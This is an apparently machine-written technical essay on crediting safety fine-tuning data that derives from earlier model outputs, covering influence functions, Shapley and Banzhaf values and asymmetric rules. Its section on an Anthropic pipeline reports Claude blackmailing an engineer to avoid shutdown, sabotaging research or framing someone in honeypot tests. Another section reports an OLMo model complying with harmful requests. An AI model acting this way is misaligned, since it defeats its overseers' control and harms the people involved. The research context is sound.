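# Crediting training data for aligned behaviour when examples descend from earlier model outputs

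## Training data made by earlier models, and what it means to credit an example

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a far smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. A typical example pairs a request with a good response. Some pairs teach the model to write code, while others teach it to refuse requests for help making a poison and to answer questions that only sound dangerous.

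Training data attribution is the study of how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behaviour. Attribution is harder when fine-tuning examples derive from earlier model outputs, as much safety data does, than when people write each example independently. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a short list of written principles, and the developers trained a model on the revisions. Each revision depends on the principle, the first answer and the model that revised it. When a model trained on thousands of these revisions refuses a harmful request, it is not obvious how to divide the credit.

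### What earlier models do to the data

An earlier model can write examples, throw some of them out, or rewrite them.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a common way of having a model write training examples. A strong reasoning model, the teacher, receives a request and the developer's safety policy, and produces a chain of reasoning and an answer. The developer removes the policy from the record, uses another model to screen out bad responses, and fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The student never receives the policy, though the policy shaped the reasoning and answers it learns from. Teacher and student can also be the same model at different stages.

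A filter's share of the credit is easy to overlook because it adds no text. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving safety training during later fine-tuning, uses a guardrail model to catch unsafe responses in the generated data. Revising and keeping those responses produced a safer model than discarding them, probably because they came from hard requests that the original model still handled unsafely.

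The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that involves all of this. Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models, used it to make the safety examples for its model Beam. A model given the written policy samples several answers to each request. A second model discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A separate model then rewrites the remaining answers so that the reasoning reads as general deliberation about safety rather than recitation of a policy. Earlier models also shape the requests. In each round, the team trains a model, generates prompts meant to make it misbehave or refuse too readily, and adds the ones that worked to the data for the next round.

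When a model makes new data from existing data, the existing data is the source and the new data is its descendant. An example's lineage is the record of which data, prompts, models and filters produced it. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, argue for keeping that record. Suppose either of two sources could have produced the same training item, and the developer stored only the item, the training run and the resulting behaviour. The stored files would be identical whichever source was used, so no scoring method applied to them could determine which source deserves the credit. Chang and Zhu study synthetic Japanese care-handoff recordings that descend from 32 hand-written scenarios. The scenario, the audio clip and a single fact within it are all reasonable things to credit, and treating them all as one "data point" makes the scores ambiguous.

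### One safety pipeline, step by step

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such data at Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers wanted to stop Claude, the company's model, from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, which it sometimes did in fictional dilemmas where it could act on its own. Their most efficient remedy was to train it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice.

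1. The researchers supply Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and a short summary of the behaviour that worries them. Apart from the instructions they write for the later steps, human-written text ends here.
2. Claude lists principles from the constitution that bear on the worry. Model output begins with this list.
3. For each principle Claude invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
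4. Claude drafts the user's message, then reviews and rewrites it. The researchers' guidance includes complaints about unnatural drafts, for instance users who introduce themselves by name.
5. Claude answers the message, with an added instruction that steers it towards the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

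The team tested the result with three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. After training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in roughly 1% of cases. The rate was 2% without the rewrite of the user's message, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without the rewrite of the answer.

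Earlier attempts had used conversations that closely resembled the tests. Training on about 10,000 such conversations, filtered so that the assistant behaved well in every one, only reduced the model's misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers also instructed the generating model to take its ethical obligations seriously, then removed that instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but the second contained more explicit reasoning about why.

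Kutasov and colleagues attribute the nineteenfold drop in misalignment to the final rewrite alone. Their experiment shows that an otherwise complete pipeline mostly fails without the rewrite, but not that the rewrite would deserve nearly all the credit under every reasonable rule. The rewriting model also needed a scenario, a draft to work on, and the constitution it was given, without which it would have had nothing to align the answer with.

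### From behaviour to numbers

In an invented example, unit A is a refusal that a person wrote, and unit B is a model's rewrite of A. A developer fine-tunes the same base model four times, once each with neither unit, only A, only B, and both. The developer then counts how many of 100 harmful requests each model refuses.

| Units used in training | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
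| A only | 60 |
| B only | 60 |
| A and B | 65 |

A *unit* is whatever receives credit separately. Here it is an example, but it could be a dataset, a filtering step or a generating model. A *coalition* is a subset of the units, imagined as the only ones used in training. Each row of the table is a coalition. The *utility* of a coalition is a number that measures the behaviour of the model trained on it. A unit's *marginal contribution* is the change in utility when it joins a given coalition. Example A adds 40 refusals when it joins the empty coalition and 5 when it joins the coalition containing only B. Credit rules such as the Shapley value average a unit's marginal contributions over many coalitions.

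Published ablations fit the same scheme. For the Anthropic pipeline, for example, the units can be its steps and the utility can be the percentage of test cases without misconduct. Adding the final rewrite to all the other steps then raises the utility by about 18 points, which is its marginal contribution to that coalition. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how much it would add to a smaller coalition.

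The empty coalition in the table scores 20 because the base model already refuses some requests, so data can earn credit only for the change from that starting point. Bad behaviour can also come from the base model. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their students with the same models before safety training and found that the unsafe responses were closer than the safe ones to the models' behaviour before that training.

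Crediting training data for aligned behaviour requires first choosing a way to measure alignment. One obvious measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The Beam figures show how the choice of measure affects which training stage gets credit. Reflection put its safety model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses, and then merged its skills with those of a second teacher by distillation, training one model to imitate both. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. During the merging, refusal fell by 4.4% and harmless compliance rose by 9.9%. Measuring refusals would therefore credit the reinforcement learning and blame the merging, while measuring helpfulness would do the reverse.

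A test score can also improve without any improvement in the behaviour it is meant to measure. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios that resembled their honeypot tests, the measured rate of misconduct fell, but separate automated audits for misalignment showed no improvement. An example with a large marginal contribution to the honeypot score might therefore be worth very little.

### Two ways to estimate a contribution

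*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers several groups of methods, and most of the argument about related data concerns two broad families. One is retraining-based methods, which train models on different subsets of the data and compare them. Some average the marginal contributions directly, while others fit a surrogate that takes little compute and predicts the outcome of a run from the list of examples in it. Retraining takes a lot of compute, since even 20 units of data have more than a million possible subsets.

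Influence functions avoid retraining. They use gradients, which describe how a small change in the model's parameters would change some quantity. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, $\ell(z;\theta)$ the loss on one example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ the behaviour of interest. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average. The best parameters then shift at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ altogether corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, and the chain rule converts the shift in parameters into a change in behaviour:

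$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The estimate is large when $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the behaviour. Because $f$ must be differentiable, practitioners use a smooth measure, such as the log-probability of a particular response, instead of a count of refusals.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neither assumption holds for large language models. Deng and colleagues report that the estimates vary with model size and training settings. They also report that, for deep networks, the estimates approximate something somewhat different from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

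The derivation changes only the weight of $z$, so any rewrite of $z$ in the training set stays there at full weight. This is another limit of the derivation for related data, and better numerical methods would not remove it.

### Deleting a source and never having had it

In the invented example, if the developer deletes A, keeps B and trains again, refusals drop from 65 to 60, so A seems to have been worth 5. But if nobody had ever written A, the model would have had nothing to rewrite, B would not exist either, and refusals would be at 20. By that calculation, A was worth 45. Both calculations use the same unit and utility, and differ only in the imagined alternative.

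Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a pre-training document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate of the effect of one does not justify a decision about another. "Removing a document" also has two meanings once other documents have come from it.

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from robotics. In *When Unlearning Fails*, Ding, Huang and Dong (2026) simulated robots that keep learning on the job. Each robot acts with the current model, saves its successful attempts and adds them to the training data. After five rounds, someone asks for certain data to be deleted. The researchers compared retraining from the start on everything else, including attempts that robots had recorded under the influence of the deleted data, with a reference run that had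 never contained the data or anything collected under its influence. They then let learning continue for eight more rounds and measured how far the deleted behaviour came back, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

After one participant's whole dataset was deleted, the smaller of two robot models scored 0.802 with ordinary retraining and 0.160 in the reference run. After all the data for one task was deleted, it scored 1.000 with ordinary retraining and 0.000 in the reference run. Keeping only a fifth of the influenced attempts was enough to restore the task almost completely. The gap was narrower, at 0.931 against 0.623, when the deletion request covered a few selected recordings. In that case, much of the behaviour returned even in the reference run, presumably because unrelated data could also teach it.

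These are robot movements, not refusals, and the loop of acting and retraining is tighter than in most language-model pipelines. But the mechanism only requires retained data to carry something over from deleted data, as a rewrite does. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested close variants directly. They built training sets that contained chosen items along with altered images or paraphrased questions and answers, then tried to make models forget the chosen items. The remaining variants preserved much of those items' influence. For the image models, this held even after retraining from scratch, the usual gold standard for deletion. For the language models, they tested only approximations of retraining, because full retraining required too much compute.

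### What people want the credit for

Which alternative matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing among finished datasets can only add or drop what exists, so the natural comparison is between training runs on existing files. For *OpenDataArena* (2025), a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory fine-tuned standard base models on one dataset at a time, covering more than 120 datasets in over 600 runs. Each score measures what a dataset adds to the base model when there is no other fine-tuning data. Two near-copies of a good dataset would therefore both score well, although a developer who already had one would gain little from adding the other.

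*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B to its training data. The model had begun to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The fault appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Twenty models had generated the data. Removing the 30,000 most suspect of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful responses by 63%, while removing the output of the four worst generating models cut them by 84%. The generating model can therefore be a useful unit of attribution, but these results don't prove that it is always better than the individual pair, because the second intervention removed all of a model's output, suspect or not.

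Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the OLMo models, describes a later audit of Olmo 3 in which Goodfire again traced lost refusals to individual preference pairs. The audit also revealed that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to measure. Credit for that behaviour could be assigned only after someone had noticed it and found a way to count it.

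A laboratory deciding whether to hire more people to write refusals needs a different comparison, one that estimates what the new source would add, including all the rewrites that models would make from it. Past credit is an uncertain guide even then because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and other data may become useful later despite having had no effect earlier.

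Payment is the most contentious use. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that attribution scores alone do not establish that anyone is entitled to compensation. When an example has descendants, payment is difficult to work out even if the scores are accurate. A developer who pays per refusal would owe A's author for 5 refusals if the rewrite counts as independent of her work, and for 45 if it doesn't. Both figures come from the same four training runs.

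## The view that every example should be scored alike

The simplest way to decide what A's author is owed is to ignore that B descends from A. Whichever of the two enters training first adds 40 refusals, and the other then adds 5. Averaging over both orders gives A and B 22.5 each, which add up to the 45 refusals gained over the base model. Supporters of this view would treat every unit in a safety dataset the same way, whether a person or a model wrote it.

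### The Shapley value and its axioms

This averaging rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ units and $v(S)$ the utility of coalition $S$. Unit $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

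The square bracket holds $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, write the same Shapley value as an average over orders of arrival. If the units arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

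- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the total utility gained.
- **Symmetry.** Two units with the same marginal contributions to every coalition get the same score. A and B are such a pair, so their scores must match.
- **Linearity.** If the utility is a weighted sum of two measures, so is each score. A developer can score refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones separately, then combine the results.
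- **Null player.** A unit that never changes the utility scores zero.

The axioms determine each unit's credit uniquely, which we can show by breaking the utility into Harsanyi dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of its gain that its smaller coalitions do not already account for. A and B have dividends of 40 each, but together they gain 45 refusals instead of 80, so the pair has a dividend of −35. Any utility is a sum of such dividends, and linearity lets us divide them one at a time. The null-player axiom gives units outside a coalition no share of its dividend. Symmetry gives the members equal shares because they are interchangeable, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the whole dividend. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) states that the Shapley value shares each coalition's dividend equally among its members. A therefore gets its own 40 plus half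 of −35, which is 22.5.

The axioms therefore imply that credit for the overlap between a source and its rewrite is split equally. Anyone who wants to credit the two unequally has to reject an axiom or change the units or the utilities.

### Other weights

Efficiency is the axiom that researchers have been most willing to drop. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, point out that doubling every score violates it but leaves the ranking unchanged, and a ranking is enough for finding bad data. Without efficiency, the axioms allow a whole family of rules, the semivalues:

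$$\psi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\omega_k\,\bar\Delta_i(k)$$

Here $\bar\Delta_i(k)$ is unit $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k$ other units. The weights $\omega_k$ are non-negative, and they sum to 1 because of a stronger null-player axiom, under which a unit that adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition scores $c$.

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, applies the Shapley value to training data and gives every coalition size the same weight. Leave-one-out, the effect of deleting one unit from the full dataset, is also a semivalue. For a dataset of five units, Data Shapley gives a weight of 1/5 to each coalition size from zero to four other units, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the coalition of four.

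| Rule | 0 others present | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Data Shapley | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Beta Shapley with parameters (4, 1) | 50% | 29% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| Data Banzhaf | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

Beta Shapley has two parameters that shift weight between small and large coalitions of training examples. Kwon and Zou favour small ones because a single example barely changes a model that already has plenty of data, so its contribution is hard to distinguish from noise. In one test, they flipped the labels of 10% of the 200 training points in each of four classification datasets. The mislabelled points clearly contributed less than the clean ones to small coalitions, but the two groups' contributions overlapped once coalitions had more than about 150 points.

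The rule reduces noise but misassigns credit when units are related. With parameters (4, 1), A and B would each score 33, for a total of 66 refusals, although training gained only 45. The rule mostly measures what each unit does alone, so it counts most of their overlap twice. It gives too little credit to units that only work together. In a pipeline, for example, a rewriting step is worth nothing without a draft to rewrite, and small coalitions will often lack one.

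*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) addresses a different kind of noise. Training twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because much of the process is random. Wang and Jia scored 20 small photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so neither method's scores were stable enough to base payments on.

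Wang and Jia define a rule's *safety margin* as the largest disturbance to the utilities that can never reverse the order of two clearly different units. They prove that the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, has the largest margin of any semivalue. A unit's Banzhaf value is the average utility of coalitions that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't. It also takes less computation to estimate, because every training run helps to score every unit. The guarantee covers the order of the scores but not their size, and the scores need not add up to the total. With two units, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, so A and B get 22.5 under either.

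### Reasons to leave ancestry out

A symmetric rule needs only the training files and a way to train on subsets of them, which is an advantage because developers often have no record of lineage. In Chang and Zhu's example, two possible sources leave identical files behind, so any rule that depends on which source was used fails. The Shapley value of those files is the same in both cases.

A symmetric rule also gives interested parties less to argue about. An answer in Anthropic's advice data depends partly on the constitution, the scenario, the draft and the model that rewrote it. If sources ranked above descendants, and money depended on the ranking, each contributor would have a reason to claim to be the source. Under a symmetric rule, a contributor could seek more credit only by arguing that its marginal contribution was larger or by dishonestly submitting the same data under several names.

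Finally, the scores cover only the data that changed the model. If a developer used A only as a prompt and then trained on B alone, A would get no score. Neither would the safety policy that developers remove from deliberative-alignment data before training. That is the right result for someone deciding which files to drop from the next run, but it is much less satisfactory for A's author.

An outsider could recompute the figure of 22.5 by testing the base model and three fine-tuned versions of it, without trusting anyone's account of who copied whom. None of this makes 22.5 the fair amount of credit for A.

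### Scoring a single training run

Another weakness of retraining-based scores is that they describe the average result of a training procedure, whereas a developer usually wants to explain one particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which computes scores from the run that produced the model.

Training consists of many small updates, each computed from a batch of examples. At update $t$, hold the model at its current parameters $w_t$ and imagine making the update with only part of the batch. The utility of that part is how far it lowers the loss on a validation example $z'$, such as a good refusal. Because each update is small, the effect is nearly linear, and example $z$ contributes approximately

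$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The product is large when learning $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with $z'$. By the linearity axiom, an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores at each update. In its fastest form the method adds almost nothing to the cost of training. Applied to GPT-2 and the Pile, a large public collection of pre-training text, it gave about 16% of the texts negative scores, and removing them made training faster and the model better.

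Under the linear formula, an example's score at a given update doesn't depend on what else is in the batch, so a source and its near-identical rewrite both get full credit. A more exact version adds a second-order term that reduces the scores of similar examples in the same batch. Neither version removes the effect of timing. If the model trains on one of the pair in an early batch and learns most of what it can from it, the other will have a smaller gradient in a later batch and receive a lower score. The division of credit therefore depends partly on the arbitrary order of the batches.

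The original formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all modern language models with adaptive methods such as Adam. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of past gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares. It moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\,m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each parameter therefore has its own effective step size, and part of every step comes from earlier batches. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training gradient in the formula with the step that Adam would take, keeping the earlier running averages as they were in the run.

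They conclude that scores built for gradient descent track contributions under Adam poorly. How poorly is unclear, because they give the correlation as 0.11 in the abstract, 0.74 in their list of contributions, and 0.84 in the experiment that compared both methods on a single run. Their own version reached 0.999 in that experiment. The experiment tested both scores against the effect of one update, so it does not show how well either would predict the outcome of retraining.

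Ding and colleagues also computed Shapley values by retraining, once with gradient descent and once with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets. They infer that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That may well be true, but Wang and Jia found correlations just as low when only the random seed changed.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had a different model paraphrase one of the training passages. They used the paraphrase as the validation example and checked where the original ranked among about 1,000 passages.

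| Method | Average rank, paraphrase | Average rank, heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley for Adam | 6.6 | 96.6 |
| In-Run Data Shapley for gradient descent | 150.0 | 192.6 |
| Influence functions | 151.8 | 152.6 |
| Search by matching words | 1.4 | 169.8 |

The Adam version links a paraphrase to its source far better than the gradient-descent version does, but simple word matching does even better when the wording stays close. The paraphrases were test items, not training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the scores would divide credit between a source and its paraphrase if the model had trained on both.

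### Shapley values for alignment data

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct application of Shapley values to alignment. It assigns a value to each whole dataset of preference pairs. Computing Shapley values for $n$ datasets would normally require $2^n-1$ training runs, one for each non-empty subset of the datasets. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, $n$ runs are enough.

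The argument applies to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which train a model $\pi$ on preference pairs while comparing it with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the log-ratio

$$h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

measures how much likelier training has made the response. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Call the log-ratios that minimise the loss on dataset $i$ $f_i(x,y)$. Since the reference model enters the loss only through the log-ratio, the same $f_i$ is best whatever model training starts from.

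Now train the base model $\pi_0$ on one dataset, use the result as both starting point and reference for the next, and continue through coalition $S$. The log-ratios add up. If $h_S$ is the log-ratio that compares the final model with $\pi_0$, then

$$h_S(x,y)=c_S(x)+\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x,y)$$

The term $c_S(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare responses. The order of the datasets makes no difference. Training the base model on dataset $i$ alone gives $f_i$, up to another constant that cancels in the same way, so one run per dataset is enough to work out how any coalition would rank a set of responses. Nine datasets therefore need 9 training runs instead of 511. We still have to calculate the 512 utilities, but this requires no further training.

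All this assumes that each stage of training reaches an exact optimum, and that the optimum is finite and unique apart from the constant. Real preference data fall well short of these conditions. A dataset with one pair per prompt doesn't determine the best log-ratio for any response outside that pair. If the comparisons never conflict, DPO's loss has no finite minimum, because widening the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss.

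Tamine and colleagues therefore tested the result under ordinary, finite training. They used four small instruction-tuned models, coalitions of three, six and nine datasets, and three orders for each coalition. They measured how strongly each model favoured the preferred response on 512 held-out pairs. Their baseline was the average difference between three runs that varied only in the random seed. Changing the order of the datasets, or reconstructing a coalition from single-dataset models instead of training on it, produced differences of at most twice that baseline. Tests with DPO on two of the models gave similar results.

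That is encouraging, but the check covers only three of the 502 coalitions that the method reconstructs for each model. The researchers did not compare their final Shapley values with values from full retraining, which would have taken all 511 runs.

The base model wrote 16 short responses to each test prompt, and each reconstructed coalition picked the one it ranked highest. A reward model, which is trained to rate responses, scored the picks, and the average rating was the coalition's utility. The team did this with three reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM. For the model Qwen2.5, datasets with a large positive value under one reward model tended to stay positive under the others, but the sizes of the values changed. Under UltraRM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, stood apart from the rest, while most of the datasets drawn from FLAN, a collection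 of standard language tasks, stayed near zero. None of the three utilities was a refusal rate, so the values can't be used to tell which dataset did most for safety.

All nine datasets are parts of UltraFeedback, whose creators collected responses from a pool of 17 language models and had GPT-4 rate them. In two of the parts, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, models also wrote the prompts. Tamine and colleagues divided the data by the origin of the prompt, so the same models contributed responses to all nine datasets and no score isolates the effect of any one model. UltraFeedback's creators also made UltraRM, the reward model that set Evol-Instruct and UltraChat apart, so it was not an independent measure.

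The additive formula also treats overlapping data differently from normal training, in which developers usually pool their datasets and train on everything at once. Pooling two identical datasets doesn't change the optimum, but training on them in sequence pushes the model twice as far. Tamine and colleagues compared pooled and sequential training on their smallest model, and the results differed on only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs. Those datasets had different prompts, though, and the difference could be much larger for a dataset and its rewrite.

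### Redundant data

Overlap causes more trouble when a developer uses the scores to choose data. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) proves that picking the examples with the highest Shapley values can produce a very poor selection even when every utility is known exactly. Suppose a dataset has four groups of three interchangeable rewrites. The first example chosen from a group adds 10 refusals if it comes from the first group and 9 if it comes from any other, and further examples from the same group add nothing. The Shapley value divides each group's contribution equally among its three members, so those in the first group score 3.33 and all the others score 3. A developer who can keep only three examples would therefore take the whole first group and gain 10 refusals, whereas taking one example from each of three groups, including the first, would gain 28.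 Leave-one-out does no better, because deleting any single example changes nothing and every score is zero.

The paper does give a guarantee for cases with less redundancy, provided that extra data never hurts and brings diminishing returns. If every unit keeps at least a fraction $r$ of its standalone value once all the others are present, choosing by Shapley value achieves at least $1-e^{-r^2}$ of the best possible result. A and B keep only 5 of their 40 refusals, so $r$ is 0.125 and the guarantee falls to about 1.6%.

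Defenders of symmetric scores can fairly reply that dividing credit and choosing data are different tasks. In the twelve-example case, the scores correctly divide the refusals gained from the whole set. A developer who picks one example, recalculates what each remaining one would add and picks again will avoid the trap. The paper also recommends removing near-duplicates first, or scoring clusters and sources instead of single examples. Both remedies require someone to decide which examples are related, so they lose some of the simplicity that made symmetric scoring attractive.

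### What no semivalue can distinguish

Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, identifies a limit on all semivalues. Even taken together, a unit's semivalues depend only on one number for each coalition size, the sum of the dividends of all coalitions of that size that include the unit. For $n$ units, there are $n^2-n+1$ independent numbers, whereas a full description of the utilities takes $2^n-1$. The counts are equal for up to three units. With four units they are 13 and 15, and with ten they are 91 and 1,023.

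An invented case, built on Fried's four-unit example, shows what is lost when every example is scored alike. People write two refusals, A1 and A2, and a model produces two rewrites, B1 and B2. Each of the four units adds 10 refusals on its own, but each overlaps with one other unit, and an overlapping pair adds 12 instead of 20. Either each rewrite overlaps with its own source, or the rewrites have drifted so that each overlaps with the other rewrite's source.

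| Coalition | Gain if rewrites overlap with their own source | Gain if rewrites overlap with the other source |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1, or A2 and B2 | 12 | 20 |
| A1 and B2, or A2 and B1 | 20 | 12 |
| A1 and A2, or B1 and B2 | 20 | 20 |
| any three | 22 | 22 |
| all four | 24 | 24 |

Every unit has a Shapley value of 6 in both columns. Data Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out also give the same scores in both columns. A developer who wanted to keep A1 and one rewrite would need to know which rewrite duplicates which source, but no choice of weights can show this.

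Fried proposes two repairs. One is to score pairs and larger groups as well as single units. Scoring up to pairs is enough to describe any game with five units or fewer, but larger games need larger groups. The other is to give up symmetry and allow some units more weight than others. The scores from all possible weightings together determine every utility. This does not favour any particular unequal rule, because a single rule still produces only one number per unit.

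It is also unclear how much of this matters for training data. Fried found that semivalues capture at least 90% of a ten-player game in most of the classic cases in economics, such as sharing the cost of an airport runway, but only about 9% when utilities are random. Fried expects data markets to lie nearer the random end, but did not measure any. Utilities from real training runs are not random, and if they depended only on how many examples a coalition contains, semivalues would capture them completely. Data with sources and rewrites are less favourable, because what a rewrite adds depends on which other examples are present.

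## The view that sources should be counted before what was made from them

A's author might object that her refusal and the model's rewrite of it are not interchangeable, because she wrote A first and B exists only because a model read it. If we stop averaging over both orders and count only the one in which A is added before B, A gets credit for the 40 refusals it adds to the base model, and B gets credit for the 5 more it adds after A. The scores still total 45 and come from the same four training runs.

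### Giving up symmetry

This way of dividing credit comes from research on explaining predictions, where the units are a model's inputs rather than its training examples. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom but drop symmetry. If one input fully determines another, both carry the same information, and symmetry makes them share the credit equally even when we know which one caused the other. Without symmetry, the orders of arrival no longer need equal weight:

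$$\phi_i^{w}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of arrival and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that arrive before $i$. The weights $w(\pi)$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Equal weights give the Shapley value.

One way to use this freedom is to give weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects. Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other inputs, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it predicts several of the later inputs.

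The opposite order is sometimes more useful. Frye and colleagues also invented a university where women mostly applied to the more competitive department. To test whether gender affected admission other than through choice of department, they let department enter before gender. Gender's score vanished when gender affected admission only through department, but not when they added a hidden system of referrals that favoured men.

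A developer who wanted to know how much A's author had contributed would count A first and credit it with 40. If the same developer already had B and wanted to know what a licence for A would add, they would count B first and credit A with 5. Both answers are consistent with B having come from A, so even a perfect record of ancestry would not determine which one to use.

When Frye and colleagues leave an input out, they average the prediction over the values it would plausibly take given the inputs already present, so a cause also provides information about its missing effects. Training examples don't work this way, because a model trained only on A learns nothing from B. Ordering the training data changes which runs count towards a score but not the data in each run, whereas the view that removing a source should also change its descendants requires changing that data.

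### Ordered groups of training data

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, apply the idea to training data with a rule called Asymmetric Data Shapley. The developer first sorts the units into ordered groups $G_1,\dots,G_Q$. Human-written refusals might form the first group, their rewrites the second, and a filter that runs on both the third. Units share a group if they need the same predecessors and none has to come before another.

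Let $E_q$ be the set of all units in groups before $G_q$. Each group plays its own game on top of what came before, in which a subset $S$ of the group is worth what it adds to those earlier units:

$$v_q(S)=v(E_q\cup S)-v(E_q)$$

Each unit in $G_q$ receives its ordinary Shapley value in that game, calculated with the earlier Shapley formula using $G_q$ in place of $N$, $|G_q|$ in place of $n$, and $v_q$ in place of $v$. If all the units belong to one group, this is Data Shapley.

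Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a given grouping, only this rule satisfies four axioms. Efficiency and linearity are standard. The null-player axiom is restricted to coalitions that fit the order, and symmetry applies only within a group. The proof breaks the utility into a constant plus the games $v_1,\dots,v_Q$, which linearity lets us score separately. Units outside $G_q$ change nothing in $v_q$, so they get none of its gain, and by efficiency the group gets all of it. Shapley's original theorem then determines how the group divides it.

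Data Shapley splits a coalition's Harsanyi dividend equally among its members, but Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the whole dividend to the members in the latest group. B therefore receives the entire −35 dividend of its pair with A and ends up with 5.

Each group's scores therefore sum to exactly what the group adds to everything before it, a property that Zheng and colleagues call group efficiency. Adding rewrites later cannot lower an original's score. The scores also depend only on coalitions that fit the order, which reduces the number of training runs. Ten units in two groups of five require 63 utilities, compared with 1,024 for Data Shapley.

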